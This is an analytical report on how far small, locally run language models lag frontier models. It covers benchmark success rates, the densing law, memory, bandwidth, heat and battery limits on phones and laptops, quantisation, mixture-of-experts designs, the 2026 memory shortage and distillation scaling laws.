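Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested more than 20 local models, which they define as models that use at most 20 billion parameters per token. They ran the models on eight kinds of AI chip, some from personal machines and some from data centres. The test set contained about a million single-turn queries (one question and one answer). Half were prompts that people had typed into ChatGPT, and half were reasoning problems with known answers. Another 38,500 queries came from MMLU Pro and SuperGPQA, two difficult multiple-choice tests.

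For questions with a known answer, success means answering correctly. Chat prompts have no single right answer, so another AI model judged the local model's reply against one from Qwen3-235B. The local reply counts as a success if the judge preferred it or considered the two equally good.

The paper describes this as a comparison with frontier models, but Qwen3-235B is an open-weight model. On the same test, GPT-5 won or tied 81.9% of the time, compared with 89.2% for GPT-OSS-120B, the best local model. GPT-OSS-120B is unlikely to be the better assistant. The chat prompts are probably too easy to separate strong models, or the judge is biased towards a certain style. The paper also names GPT-4o as the judge in one appendix and Qwen3-235B in another. If the second is correct, Qwen3-235B was judging its own replies.

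The study's best-known result is that local models can handle 88.7% of queries, meaning that at least one of the 20-odd models answered each of those queries successfully. To match that figure, a user would have to keep all the models available and know which one to ask each time. A larger pool is also more likely to produce a successful answer by chance. If 20 people guess independently at a question with ten options, there is an 88% chance that at least one is right. The models were not guessing at random, and few of the queries were multiple-choice, but the same effect helps any large pool. On the reasoning problems, the local pool even beat the closed frontier models by 88.3% to 82.9%, which the researchers attribute to this kind of selection.

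A system that chooses between models can be useful even if it makes some mistakes. In a simulation of one day's traffic of 80.2 million queries, four small models could handle 80.7% of them. Software that sent 80% of queries to the right place, and the rest to a large cloud model, reduced costs by 59%.

The better figure for one person with one model is 71.3%, the success rate of GPT-OSS-120B. The researchers ran this model, which has about 120 billion parameters, on an Apple desktop with 128 GB of memory. The table shows how the rate falls with smaller models. The machines listed for the three middle-sized models are estimates based on four-bit quantisation.

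| Model | Machine | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Best of more than 20 models for each query | Hypothetical | 88.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Computer with 128 GB | 71.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | Laptop with 24 GB | 60.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Laptop with 16 GB | 57.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | Laptop with 8 GB | 49.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, four-bit | iPhone 16 Pro | 38.0% |

The phone result comes from a smaller set of queries, so it is not strictly comparable with the others. On that set, the same four-bit model scored 44.5% on the Apple desktop. The researchers attribute the difference to coarser compression and the phone's limited memory.

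The best local models have improved impressively, but partly because they run on larger machines. In 2023 the best was Mixtral 8x7B, with 47 billion parameters and a success rate of 23.2%. A year later Llama 3.1 8B reached 48.7% with about a sixth as many parameters, which is strong evidence that small models had improved. The best local model in 2025 reached 71.3%, but it was 15 times larger. At a constant size, the improvement from Llama 3.1 8B to Qwen3-8B was about 9 points, well under half of the best model's gain that year.

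Progress was also uneven. GPT-OSS-120B succeeded on 88.9% of chat prompts but only 64.9% of the reasoning problems. On the hardest sixth of the reasoning problems, local models' success rate rose only from 3.3% to 4.7% between 2023 and 2025. That result is partly circular, because the researchers defined the hardest group as problems that the models of August 2025 could not solve.

The main study did not include agent work, in which a model uses tools and takes many steps. An appendix reports a small test of 245 such tasks. MiniMax-M2.5, an open-weight model, completed 37.5% of command-line tasks on an Apple desktop and 39.7% on a server. On general assistant tasks, the figures were 14.2% and 16.4%. The model therefore lost little accuracy when it ran on a personal machine. But the researchers tested no closed frontier models on these tasks, so the results don't show how far a local agent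 would lag behind them.

This omission matters because a count of queries gives a short chat the same weight as a long job. Suppose 90 out of 100 requests are chats of 500 tokens and the other 10 are agent tasks of 500,000 tokens. Personal devices that handled every chat would serve 90% of the requests but produce less than 1% of the tokens, so most requests could move to personal devices while most of the computing stayed in data centres.

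### The densing law

How quickly devices can take on harder work depends on how much capability developers can fit into a model of a given size. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, call this capability density and define it as:

ρ = N_eff / N

N is the model's number of parameters. N_eff, its effective size, is the number a reference model would need to get the same benchmark score. To calculate it, the researchers trained a family of small reference models with between 5 million and 828 million parameters. They fitted one curve relating a model's size to its loss on benchmark answers, and another relating loss to benchmark score. They then used the second curve to convert a model's score to a loss, and the first to convert that loss to a reference model size. A model with 4 billion parameters that performs like a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of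 12/4, or 3.

The researchers calculated the density of 29 open-weight base models from their scores on five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. The first Llama model, from February 2023, had a density below 0.1, while the densest models of 2024 reached about 3. The highest density available at any time grew exponentially:

ln(ρ_max) = At + B

A is about 0.007 when t is measured in days, so the maximum density doubles roughly every 3.3 months. Xiao and colleagues conclude that a model half the size of the current best can match it after about three months.

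If this rate continued, one of the largest open-weight models, with a trillion parameters, could be shrunk to fit on a top gaming card in about 15 months. It would have to become 25 times smaller, which takes 4.6 doublings. Fitting it on a phone with 12 GB of memory would mean making it 100 times smaller, which would take about 22 months. These may be overestimates, because the largest models are often not the densest (Xiao and colleagues give Llama 3.1 405B as an example), and a smaller model should be able to match an inefficient large one sooner.

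Another weakness of the law is its reliance on benchmarks. Developers can train a model on material similar to the tests, which raises its measured density without improving it equally at other tasks. The researchers acknowledge this and note that the growth rate depends on the benchmarks and the reference model. Some of them work for ModelBest, the company behind the MiniCPM models, which they use both as their reference and as one of their main examples of progress.

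Factual knowledge does not seem to follow the law that density doubles every 3.5 months at all. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reports a test of 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026. A tenfold increase in parameters added about 15 percentage points to a model's score on factual questions. Under the law, models of a fixed size should have gained about 15 points a year. The measured gain was 0.13 points a month, or about 1.6 a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. On this evidence, a phone model with 10 billion parameters would score about 30 points below a trillion-parameter model, and waiting for better small models would not help much. A device can look facts up, but only with a connection or a stored reference work.

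### How far behind are open and local models?

A more direct measure is the lag between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its appearance in open-weight models or on personal devices. The lag to open-weight models and the lag to devices are worth separating, because a model that anyone can download may still be much too large for a personal device.

Open-weight models currently take about four months to match state-of-the-art closed models on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, calculate this average for the period since January 2026. Their previous estimate, from October 2025, was three months. The average gap in score was 8 points. In Epoch AI's data, for example, the open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4 three days later. At the index's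 recent growth of 14 points a year, 8 points would take almost seven months. The measured lag is probably shorter because the frontier advances in jumps, and the first closed model to match a given score often goes well past it.

Open-weight models are further behind in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the lag at six to seven months in October 2026, using a cyber version of the index. The leading open-weight model on that measure is Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that its predecessor, GLM-5.2, trailed the frontier by about four months on narrow cyber tasks and seven months on longer simulated attacks. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyber work when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

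Epoch AI compared frontier models with open-weight models small enough to run on one top gaming card. Based on models released up to August 2025, the small models lagged the frontier by 6 to 12 months. That figure includes the lag of open-weight models in general. If those were about three months behind at the time, the need to fit on a gaming card added roughly another three to nine months.

Epoch AI's ECI scores allow a rough update of the lag between frontier models and models that fit on personal devices. Qwen 3.5 Flash, listed in the data as the hosted version of a 35-billion-parameter model, scored 144.9 in February 2026. A model of that size would take up about 22 GB if quantised to about 0.62 GB per billion parameters, as Gemma 4 is, and would fit on an RTX 5090. OpenAI's o3 had passed that score by April 2025, about ten months earlier. The Qwen estimate is uncertain, with a range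 of 141 to 151, and one model can't establish a trend, but the result gives no sign that the lag has changed much since 2025.

| Type of model | Measure | Lag behind the frontier | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight model | ECI, since January 2026 | 4 months | Edwards and Emberson |
| Best open-weight model | Cyber ECI, October 2026 | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |
| GLM-5.2, open-weight | Narrow cyber tasks, June 2026 | 4 months | AISI |
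| GLM-5.2, open-weight | Longer cyber tasks, June 2026 | 7 months | AISI |
| Fits on one gaming card | Several benchmarks, to August 2025 | 6–12 months | Epoch AI |
| Fits on one gaming card | ECI, February 2026, one model | about 10 months | Calculated from Epoch AI's scores |

### Months or years

Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, claimed in July 2026 that the gap between the frontier and personal hardware is a matter of years. His claim appears to contradict the measurements, but the size of the gap depends on the benchmark, the length of the task and the device.

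Epoch AI warns that developers of small open models are more likely to optimise them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer than on benchmarks. In its data, for example, Tencent's Hunyuan 4B (August 2025) scored 61% on the science questions in GPQA, slightly more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored the previous October. On MMLU Pro, which covers many more subjects, it scored 52% against Claude's 77%. It was 11 months behind the frontier on GPQA and at least 17 months behind on MMLU Pro. Tuning for benchmarks may explain part of this difference, and a small model's limited factual knowledge may explain some of the rest.

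Other small models show the opposite pattern. When Google released Gemma 3 27B in March 2025, it was a year behind on GPQA but less than five months behind on LMArena, which ranks models by people's blind votes on their answers. Developers can make a small model pleasant to talk to long before they can make it equally good at science.

AISI's results for GLM-5.2 suggest that the lag is greater on longer tasks. Small differences in reliability barely affect scores on short questions, but Fogelson and colleagues showed that they can greatly change the length of task a model can complete. A local model could therefore be only a few months behind the frontier model on a benchmark of single questions and still be unable to do the long tasks that the frontier model can do.

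Brundage's claim also becomes more plausible as the device gets smaller. An RTX 5090 is personal hardware, but few people own one. The evidence for phones is mixed. In Epoch AI's data, an 8-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek released in May 2025 came within a point of OpenAI's o1-mini, then eight months old, on an index of several benchmarks. Quantised to four bits, it would fit in the memory of an iPhone 18 Pro. But it is a reasoning model that generates a lot of text before it answers, which is slow on a phone. The densing law gives a longer lag of a little over two years, if the best open-weight models are four months behind and a phone-sized model takes another 22 months to match them.

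A lag of years is too pessimistic for short questions on a top gaming graphics card but quite plausible for long agent tasks on a phone, though the two-year estimate extrapolates from benchmark scores that may already overstate what small models can do.

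## What the hardware of a phone or laptop allows

A model with good benchmark scores is usable on a phone or laptop only if the device has enough memory to hold it, can read its parameters fast enough to produce text at a tolerable speed, and can keep doing so without overheating or draining its battery. Simple arithmetic gives a good idea of these limits and shows why the same model is much cheaper to run in a data centre, where one chip can serve many people at once.

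### Memory

A model with N parameters, stored at b bits each, needs:

memory in bytes = N × b / 8 + working memory

At four bits each, 27 billion parameters take up 13.5 GB. Real files are larger because developers keep some parameters at higher precision. With Gemma 4's ratio of file size to parameter count, a model of this size would take nearly 17 GB.

Most of the working memory is the key-value cache. For every token in the conversation, each layer of the model stores two lists of numbers, called keys and values, so that the software doesn't have to calculate them again for the next token. Layers divide this work among several units called heads. The cache grows with the length of the conversation:

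cache in bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number × tokens

In *LLM Inference at the Edge*, Tummalapalli, Pal and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen 2.5 1.5B on several devices. The model has 28 layers, each with two key-value heads of 128 numbers. At two bytes per number, every token adds about 29 kilobytes to memory use. A conversation that filled its 32,768-token context would need 0.94 GB, more than the 0.75 GB that the parameters take at four bits each. Gemma 4 12B is eight times larger but needs only 0.28 GB for a conversation of about that length, so careful design can save a lot of memory.

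### Speed

A chip generates text one token at a time, and for each token it has to read every parameter the model uses. It performs only one or two operations for each byte it reads, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field. A data-centre chip could do roughly 300 in the same time, so it spends most of that time waiting for its memory. The maximum speed therefore depends on memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can read its memory:

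tokens per second ≤ bandwidth / bytes read per token

The review gives a flagship phone's memory bandwidth as 77 GB a second. An 8-billion-parameter model at four bits takes up 4 GB, so the phone can generate at most 19 tokens a second, which is faster than most people read. Phone makers advertise how many trillion operations their chips can do each second. A higher number doesn't raise the limit on generation speed, but it does mean a shorter wait before an answer starts, because a chip can process many tokens of the prompt together.

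The table applies the formula to the 27-billion-parameter model at its minimum size of 13.5 GB. The last column shows how long each machine would take to generate a million tokens, which a long reasoning or agent task might require. The bandwidth of the M4 Max, an Apple chip used in laptops and desktops, comes from Saad-Falcon and colleagues, and the gaming card's is its nominal specification.

| Machine | Bandwidth (GB per second) | Does the model fit? | Maximum tokens per second | Time for a million tokens |
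|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre chip (NVIDIA B200) | 8,000 | Yes | 593 | 28 minutes |
| Gaming card (RTX 5090) | 1,792 | Yes, in 32 GB | 133 | 2.1 hours |
| Laptop (M4 Max) | 546 | Yes, in 36 GB or more | 40 | 6.9 hours |
| Flagship phone | 77 | No, not in 12 GB | 5.7 if it did fit | 49 hours if it did fit |

Actual times would be longer because the chip also has to read the growing cache and an agent spends time reading files and the output of its tools. Seven hours may be acceptable for a job that runs overnight, but not for someone who has to check each step before the next one starts.

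More memory lets a laptop hold a larger model but doesn't make the laptop faster. A laptop with 128 GB has room for a 100-billion-parameter model at four bits. If the model used all its parameters for every token, the chip would have to read 50 GB for each one, so the M4 Max could generate at most 11 tokens a second and would need more than a day for the million-token task.

### Heat and battery

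Phones have no fan, and the review estimates that they can sustain between one and ten watts. Tummalapalli and colleagues measured the effect of heat by having Qwen 2.5 1.5B write the same long essay 20 times, with one-second pauses. An iPhone 16 Pro began at 40 tokens a second, slowed sharply by the third essay and ended at about 24. Saad-Falcon and colleagues give the phone's bandwidth as 60 GB a second, which would allow 80 tokens a second by the bandwidth formula, so the hot phone ran at less than a third of its theoretical maximum.

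A Samsung Galaxy S24 Ultra settled at about 10 tokens a second, with its screen off and its software set to limit heat. One of these settings made the phone take 91 seconds to process a prompt of only 258 tokens. The researchers attribute this delay to the software, not the chip. A laptop with an RTX 4050 graphics chip held 132 tokens a second at 34 watts on battery power.

Once hot, the iPhone would take nearly 12 hours to generate a million tokens with this very small model. Its battery fell by 5% over about 16,000 tokens, so the task would use roughly three full charges. The laptop's battery fell by 12% over the test. The paper estimates that it would last two to three hours under continuous use, but at the measured rate it would be empty in about 45 minutes. These results show how far sustained speed can fall below the peak, but they are a poor basis for ranking the chips, because the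 test covered only one device of each type, with one model and one prompt, and each device ran different software.

Many laptops have no separate graphics chip. Alvarez, Genuardi and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Energy Efficiency of Local LLMs*, ran an 8-billion-parameter model on the main processor of a MacBook Pro M2. Running the model drew up to 43 watts and took 13 seconds per prompt, and the amount of computation grew roughly in proportion to the length of the input. A compressed version used about half the energy. However, the researchers work for a company that develops this kind of compression, and they measured how closely the answers resembled those of a larger model, not whether the answers were correct.

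Using a server also takes power from the phone, for its screen and radio. In one test of a text-polishing feature, *EnerInfer* (2026) found that running the model locally used at least 38% more of the phone's power than sending the text to a server, not counting the server's own power. The phone's default settings ran the processor and memory at full speed even though the processor was waiting for the memory. Better control of both raised tokens per joule by 38%, so software can recover some of the lost battery life.

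### Serving one person or many

When 64 people use the same model on a server, the chip can read each parameter once and use it for all 64 conversations. This is called batching. A phone usually has only one conversation to serve, so it has to read the whole model to generate each token.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues measured the benefit of batching queries on a B200 running Qwen3-8B. Processing 64 queries at once instead of one raised the chip's power draw from 255 to 883 watts but cut the energy per query from 6,449 to 548 joules. These figures imply that 64 answers took about 40 seconds together, compared with 25 seconds for a single answer. For GPT-OSS-120B, accuracy per joule rose almost 20-fold.

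Batching helps a provider less when conversations are long, because each one needs its own cache and fewer fit in memory, or when too few requests arrive at once to fill the batch. A device can also batch to some extent, by running several attempts at a problem in parallel or by sharing one model among several apps. It can also use speculative decoding, in which a much smaller model guesses the next few tokens and the main model checks them together. When the guesses are right, the device can exceed the limit in the formula, which assumes one token per reading.

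The same study compared the chips without batching, running identical Qwen3 models one query at a time. The B200 achieved 1.4 times the M4 Max's accuracy per watt and 1.6 to 2.3 times its accuracy per joule, which also accounts for how long each answer takes. The SambaNova SN40L, a specialised data-centre chip, achieved up to 7.4 times the M4 Max's accuracy per joule.

The per-watt result is doubtful. The models were equally accurate on both chips, so any difference in accuracy per watt depends only on power. Dividing the accuracy by the published scores gives about 350 watts for the M4 Max and 250 for the B200. But the paper lists 145 watts as the lowest power among the accelerators it tested, and that figure is almost certainly for the M4 Max. If the M4 Max drew 145 watts, it had higher accuracy per watt than the B200, and the two chips used about the same energy per query on Qwen3-8B.

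Accuracy per watt can also be a misleading measure, because it favours a slow machine that draws little power. In the study's small test of agent tasks, the M4 Max scored almost four times higher per watt than a server with eight H100 chips. But it took about 11 times as long and, by the paper's measurements, used two to three times as much energy for each task. Power draw determines whether a device overheats, but battery life and the electricity bill depend on the total energy used.

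Batching gives the data centre a much clearer energy advantage. By the study's figures, a B200 processing 64 queries at once gets 28 times as much accuracy per joule from Qwen3-8B as an M4 Max processing one. Correcting the M4 Max's power to 145 watts would reduce this to about 11 times. The measurement also leaves out the server's cooling and other equipment, which more than doubled the power per chip in Epoch AI's estimate for Llama's training. Including that overhead as well, a busy server would still be nearly five times as efficient as the M4 Max.

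Using local models could still save energy. In the study's simulation of a day's traffic, sending suitable queries to small models on personal machines used 64% less energy than sending everything to Qwen3-235B in a data centre. Most of the simulated saving came from using smaller models, not from the efficiency of the local hardware. A provider that ran the same small models on busy servers could presumably save even more.

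### Fewer bits per parameter

Quantising from 16 bits to four lets a device hold a model four times as large, or generate text up to four times as fast with the same model. The review notes that two generations of NVIDIA's data-centre chips also raised bandwidth about fourfold.

Reducing a model's precision lowers its accuracy moderately. Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested eight models and found that accuracy fell by about 2.5 percentage points from 16 bits to eight, and by about the same amount from eight to four. Energy use fell by a factor of 3 to 3.5 overall. On the SuperGPQA test, Qwen3-14B scored 54.5% at 16 bits and 49.0% at four. The much smaller Qwen3-4B scored 48.5% at 16 bits, where it takes up slightly more memory than the larger model does at four. The two models therefore performed about equally well on this test when each used about 8 GB. The half-point difference is too small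 to support the researchers' conclusion that size matters more than precision.

Quantisation can do more damage to models that developers have trained for longer. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024) gives a formula for the loss that it adds to a finished model:

added loss = C × (D^γ₁ / N^γ₂) × e^(−P/γ₃)

D is the number of training tokens, N the number of parameters and P the number of bits per parameter after quantisation. C and the three exponents are positive constants fitted to experiments. More training data therefore increases the damage, and more parameters reduce it. With enough data or few enough bits, further training can make the quantised model worse, because the damage grows faster than the loss before quantisation falls.

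*Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) found a similar result in several model families. Its explanation is that a model can tolerate small errors in its parameters early in training, because they are still changing a lot, but later depends more on their exact values.

In both results, developers quantised the models after training. Google and Apple instead simulate the rounding during training, which should reduce the damage. Both report little loss of accuracy, but that doesn't show how much further the method can go.

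At two bits per parameter, the 27-billion-parameter model would take up 6.75 GB. A phone with 12 GB of memory might just hold it and could generate at most 11 tokens a second. But in the formula above, each bit removed multiplies the added loss by the same factor, so going from three bits to two adds more loss than going from eight to seven. Some developers have claimed good results at one or two bits, but Saad-Falcon and colleagues consider the accuracy of such models an open question, and few chips have dedicated hardware for these formats. A convincing test would compare a one-bit or two-bit model with a smaller four-bit model that takes up the same memory, on difficult tasks that the low-bit model's developers had not chosen.

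### Smaller models trained for longer

Training a small model on far more text than Chinchilla's rule recommends, as Google did with Gemma 3, improves it without making it larger or slower to run. But by the refitted Chinchilla formula, unlimited further training of the 12B version would remove less than a fifth of its remaining reducible loss.

A phone-sized model stops benefiting from extra training text sooner than a larger one. With 4 billion parameters, the size penalty alone is 0.22, more than Chinchilla's whole reducible loss of 0.157. Today's small models are much better than this suggests because developers have improved their data and methods since the experiments behind the formula, and can train small models on the outputs of larger ones. But with data and methods held fixed, extra text eventually stops helping, and quantisation after training may cancel some of the gain before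 then.

### Using only part of the model

Mixture-of-experts models can generate text faster than other models of the same size because the chip reads only some of their parameters for each token. The Gemma 4 model with 26 billion parameters uses about 4 billion at a time. At four bits per parameter, it occupies at least 13 GB, but the chip reads only about 2 GB per token. An M4 Max could therefore generate up to 273 tokens a second and finish the million-token task in about an hour instead of seven. The model works well on a laptop with plenty of memory but is still too large for a phone.

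Apple has tried to get round the memory limit as well. Its most powerful on-device model, AFM 3 Core Advanced, has 20 billion parameters, stored in the phone's flash memory alongside photos and apps. Flash is cheaper and more plentiful than working memory but much slower. If the model had to load a different 2 GB of parameters for each token and flash supplied 4 GB a second, each token would take half a second.

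The model therefore selects a set of experts after reading the prompt, loads them into working memory and uses them for a while, instead of choosing new ones for every token. Many of the parameters stay in working memory all the time, which further reduces the traffic. Only 1 to 4 billion parameters are active, depending on the task.

The hardware review says that no practical mixture-of-experts model yet exists for a phone with about 8 GB of memory and a 10-watt power limit. Apple's design needs a device with 12 GB, so it does not disprove this, but it does show that a phone can store more parameters than fit in its working memory. That could be especially useful for factual knowledge, which seems to depend heavily on a model's total size. However, Apple's announcement reports tests of this model only on speech, where its voices and dictation were clearly better than those of Apple's existing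 systems. Those tests used the 1-billion-parameter setting, so they don't show whether the model answers questions as well as an ordinary 20-billion-parameter model.

### What companies shipped in 2026

Most models that come with phones are much smaller. According to the hardware review, flagship phones from Samsung, Google and Motorola can run models with up to about 4 billion parameters at four bits per parameter. Android Authority's *With RAM prices soaring, it's time next-gen phone specs got creative* reports that Google reserves 3 GB of memory on its latest Pixel phones for its on-device model, Gemini Nano, so that the model can respond immediately. At Gemma 4's memory use per parameter, 3 GB would hold fewer than 5 billion parameters.

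Apple's basic on-device model, AFM 3 Core, has 3 billion parameters. Apple sends harder requests to larger models on Private Cloud Compute, servers that it says never store users' data or share it with anyone, including Apple. The most capable of these, AFM 3 Cloud Pro, handles complex reasoning and tasks that require tools, and runs on NVIDIA chips in Google's data centres. According to Apple's developer guide, an app can use the on-device model or a cloud model such as Claude or Gemini through the same programming interface, and can switch between models during a session.

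By Apple's own measurements, its server models have also improved faster than its on-device models. Apple's graders preferred the new on-device model's answers to those of the 2025 version on 45.6% of prompts, and the older model's answers on 23.3%. For the main server model, the figures were 64.7% and 8.7%. Each comparison is only with a model's predecessor, and the 2025 server model may have had more room for improvement. Still, Apple has kept improving its server models as its on-device models have got better.

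### The memory shortage

Memory for personal devices has become more expensive because data centres need memory too. In February, the market research firm IDC said that manufacturers were favouring high-bandwidth memory for AI servers over memory for consumer devices (MacRumors, *DRAM Shortage Will Cause 'Seismic Shift' in Smartphone Market*, 2026). IDC did not expect the shortage to ease before mid-2027 or prices to return to their 2025 level afterwards. By December it was forecasting that phone shipments would fall by 14% in 2026 and another 12.6% in 2027 (Gangwar, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*, 2026). It expected the average price of a phone to rise by 16.5% in 2027, to $682.

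Cheaper phones are affected most. Rao (2026), in *Thanks, AI companies*, cites Omdia, another market research firm, which found that memory made up 59% of the component costs of phones under $400 in early 2026. Omdia still expected shipments of more expensive phones to grow by 5.7% that year. Lilly (2026), in *Could AI Memory Demand Wipe Out Budget Phones?*, warns that budget models could have lower specifications in 2027.

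These are mostly forecasts, so the average phone may not have less memory yet. Saad-Falcon and colleagues calculate that the memory of the best-equipped local hardware grew 126-fold between 2012 and 2025, but a model can reach most people only if ordinary devices have room for it. Android Authority suggests that the maker of a $799 phone could fit 8 GB instead of 12 GB and spend the difference on a better camera. Reserving 3 GB for an AI model would then leave only 5 GB for everything else. Higher prices would also lead people to keep their old phones for longer, so capable on-device models could take years to reach most users even after developers had made them small enough for the newest phones.

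## Whether small models depend on large ones

Phones gain memory slowly, so most further progress on devices has to come from better models of the same size. Some ways of improving a small model require a larger one. If most of the gains come from these, progress on devices depends on frontier training and would fade without it. If better data and methods are enough, small models could keep improving without larger ones, although training them would still take a data centre.

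### How developers make a small model strong

In ordinary pretraining, if the text reads "She poured the tea into a cup", only the probability the model gave to "cup" counts. In distillation, the student learns from all of its larger teacher's probabilities, perhaps 60% for "cup", 25% for "mug" and 5% for "glass". The software then adjusts the student to minimise:

loss = −Σ p(a) × ln q(a)

p(a) is the teacher's probability for token a, q(a) is the student's, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The student learns from this one sentence that a mug was also likely and a spoon was not. Without a teacher, it would need many sentences to learn this.

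A teacher model can also generate text for the student to train on, which is one form of synthetic data. This works even when the developer can't see the teacher's probabilities. DeepSeek made a set of small reasoning models this way from R1's output.

Alibaba combined both methods in its Qwen3 family. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a two-phase training process for the six smaller models, which range from 0.6 billion to 30 billion parameters. In the first phase, the smaller model trains on answers written by larger models, some with a chain of reasoning and some without. In the second, it writes its own answers, and training adjusts its probabilities towards those that Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B gives for the same text. The smaller model can then learn how to continue after its own mistakes, which a stronger model's answers seldom contain. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical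 Report* (2025), Alibaba used the same process for the small models in a later family that also handles images.

A later paper, *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026), gives an idea of how much a teacher adds by comparing a new distillation method with RL alone. Qwen3-1.7B started with an average score of 10% on AIME mathematics competition problems. RL alone raised this to about 25% after 150 updates and 35% after 240. With Qwen3-8B as the teacher, the model passed 41% within 150 updates.

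The teacher had already had 105 RL updates on this kind of task. If compute per update is proportional to parameter count, those updates used about as much compute as 500 of the student's. The small model needed little compute to improve because it learned from a larger one that had already used much more.

A small model can be improved without a teacher model by training it on far more text than Chinchilla's rule recommends. The refitted Chinchilla formula predicts that a 12-billion-parameter model would have a reducible loss of 0.294 after training on the recommended 240 billion tokens, and 0.185 after 12 trillion, the number Google used for Gemma 3 12B. Reaching the lower loss by Chinchilla's rule would take less than a third of the compute, but the model would need about 45 billion parameters, nearly four times as many. These figures are only a rough guide to what the extra text contributes,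 because they describe ordinary training and Google also distilled its model.

### When a teacher helps

The most careful measurements of distillation come from Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*. The researchers, at Apple and the University of Oxford, trained students and teachers with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. They varied the teacher's size and its training data separately, and found that both affect the student only through the teacher's own loss. A small teacher that has trained for a long time is as useful as a larger one with the same loss. Their formula for the student's loss is:

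L_S = L_T + g × (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

g = L_T^(−c₀) × [1 + (L_T / (d₁ × L₀))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁)

L_T is the teacher's loss, N is the student's parameter count and D is the number of tokens the student trains on. L₀ is the loss the same student would reach through ordinary training on the same number of tokens. The other letters are positive constants fitted to the experiments.

A better teacher lowers L_T but raises g, which reflects how hard the teacher is to imitate. The student benefits at first, but once the teacher is too far ahead of what the student could achieve alone, g grows faster than L_T falls, and a stronger teacher produces a worse student. Researchers call this the capacity gap. Busbridge and colleagues reproduce it in a simple mathematical model, where a stronger teacher uses some of its limited capacity on patterns the student can't represent, which leaves less for patterns the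 student could have learned.

A frontier model is therefore not necessarily the best teacher for a model small enough to run on a phone. Developers can distil in stages, through models of intermediate size, or choose a weaker teacher. When Busbridge and colleagues included the compute for training and running the teacher, the best teacher was at most slightly larger than the student.

That compute can be considerable. With the usual approximations, the total for one student is:

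FLOP ≈ 6 × N_S × D_S + 2 × N_T × D_S + 6 × N_T × D_T

The first term is the compute for training the student, the second is for calculating the teacher's probabilities for the student's text, and the third is for training the teacher. Training a student with 4 billion parameters on a trillion tokens takes 2.4 × 10²² FLOP. For a teacher with 30 billion parameters, calculating the probabilities for those tokens takes 6 × 10²² FLOP, and training by Chinchilla's rule takes 10.8 × 10²². Distillation therefore needs eight times as much compute in total as training the student alone.

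For a developer that needs only one small model and has no teacher, ordinary training produces a better model than distillation for the same total compute. Distillation is more efficient if the teacher already exists or has other uses, and if the student's own training budget is below a threshold that rises with the student's size. Above that threshold, ordinary training catches up, because a teacher helps the student reach a given loss sooner but does not lower the minimum loss that a model of its size can reach.

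A company that already sells access to a large model has a teacher, so distillation is cheap. These results suggest that small models depend on large ones mainly for economic reasons, since they could reach the same loss without a teacher if they were trained for long enough. But the experiments covered only pretraining on one collection of web text that is poorly suited to testing reasoning, so the results may not apply to the later training that turned Qwen3's small models into reasoning models. Google also distilled Gemma 3 12B, even though it trained the model on more than 20 times as many tokens as the largest run in the study.

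### How quickly training methods improve

Estimates of algorithmic efficiency, or how little compute is needed for a fixed level of performance, differ enormously, and distillation is one of the reasons. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. They combined many benchmarks into a single capability score, C, and assumed that it depends on training compute, F, as follows:

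C = k × ln F + b

Here k measures the benefit of more compute, and b measures the quality of the training methods. Estimates of k from three generations of Meta's Llama models averaged 0.168. These models suit the estimate because those within a generation share a training recipe. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which is equivalent to multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

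The range is 1 to 50 times a year, mostly because k is so uncertain. The Llama 2 models alone imply a fourfold improvement and the Llama 3.1 models twentyfold, a result Ho and colleagues are suspicious of. They left out distilled models because the compute for a student's final run does not include the compute used to train its teacher.

A more direct method is to find the model that reached each benchmark score with the least training compute, and see how quickly that minimum fell. From 2023 to 2025, it fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year, depending on how one averages the scores. This measures how quickly developers can catch up with a capability that already exists. It includes distilled models and improvements from later training, but leaves out the extra compute used for longer reasoning. It also favours models tuned to the benchmarks. If the first model to reach a score used compute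 inefficiently, the next efficient one makes progress look even faster.

This kind of estimate can miss the compute used to train a teacher model, as it does for Qwen3-30B, a mixture-of-experts model. Qwen3-30B surpassed Qwen2.5-72B after seven and a half months with about a tenth of the training compute, which implies that the compute needed falls about 40-fold a year. But it is one of the six models that Alibaba distilled. It uses about 3 billion parameters per token, whereas its possible teachers use 32 billion and 22 billion. If they all trained on the same amount of text, either teacher took between seven and eleven times as much compute as the student. Including the teacher's compute would cancel most or all of the saving.

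However, the base versions of Qwen3-30B and Qwen2.5-72B were already very close in ability before any of this later training. Better data, better methods and more training text per parameter must therefore explain much of why the smaller model nearly matches the larger one, unless larger models also wrote a good part of the pretraining text.

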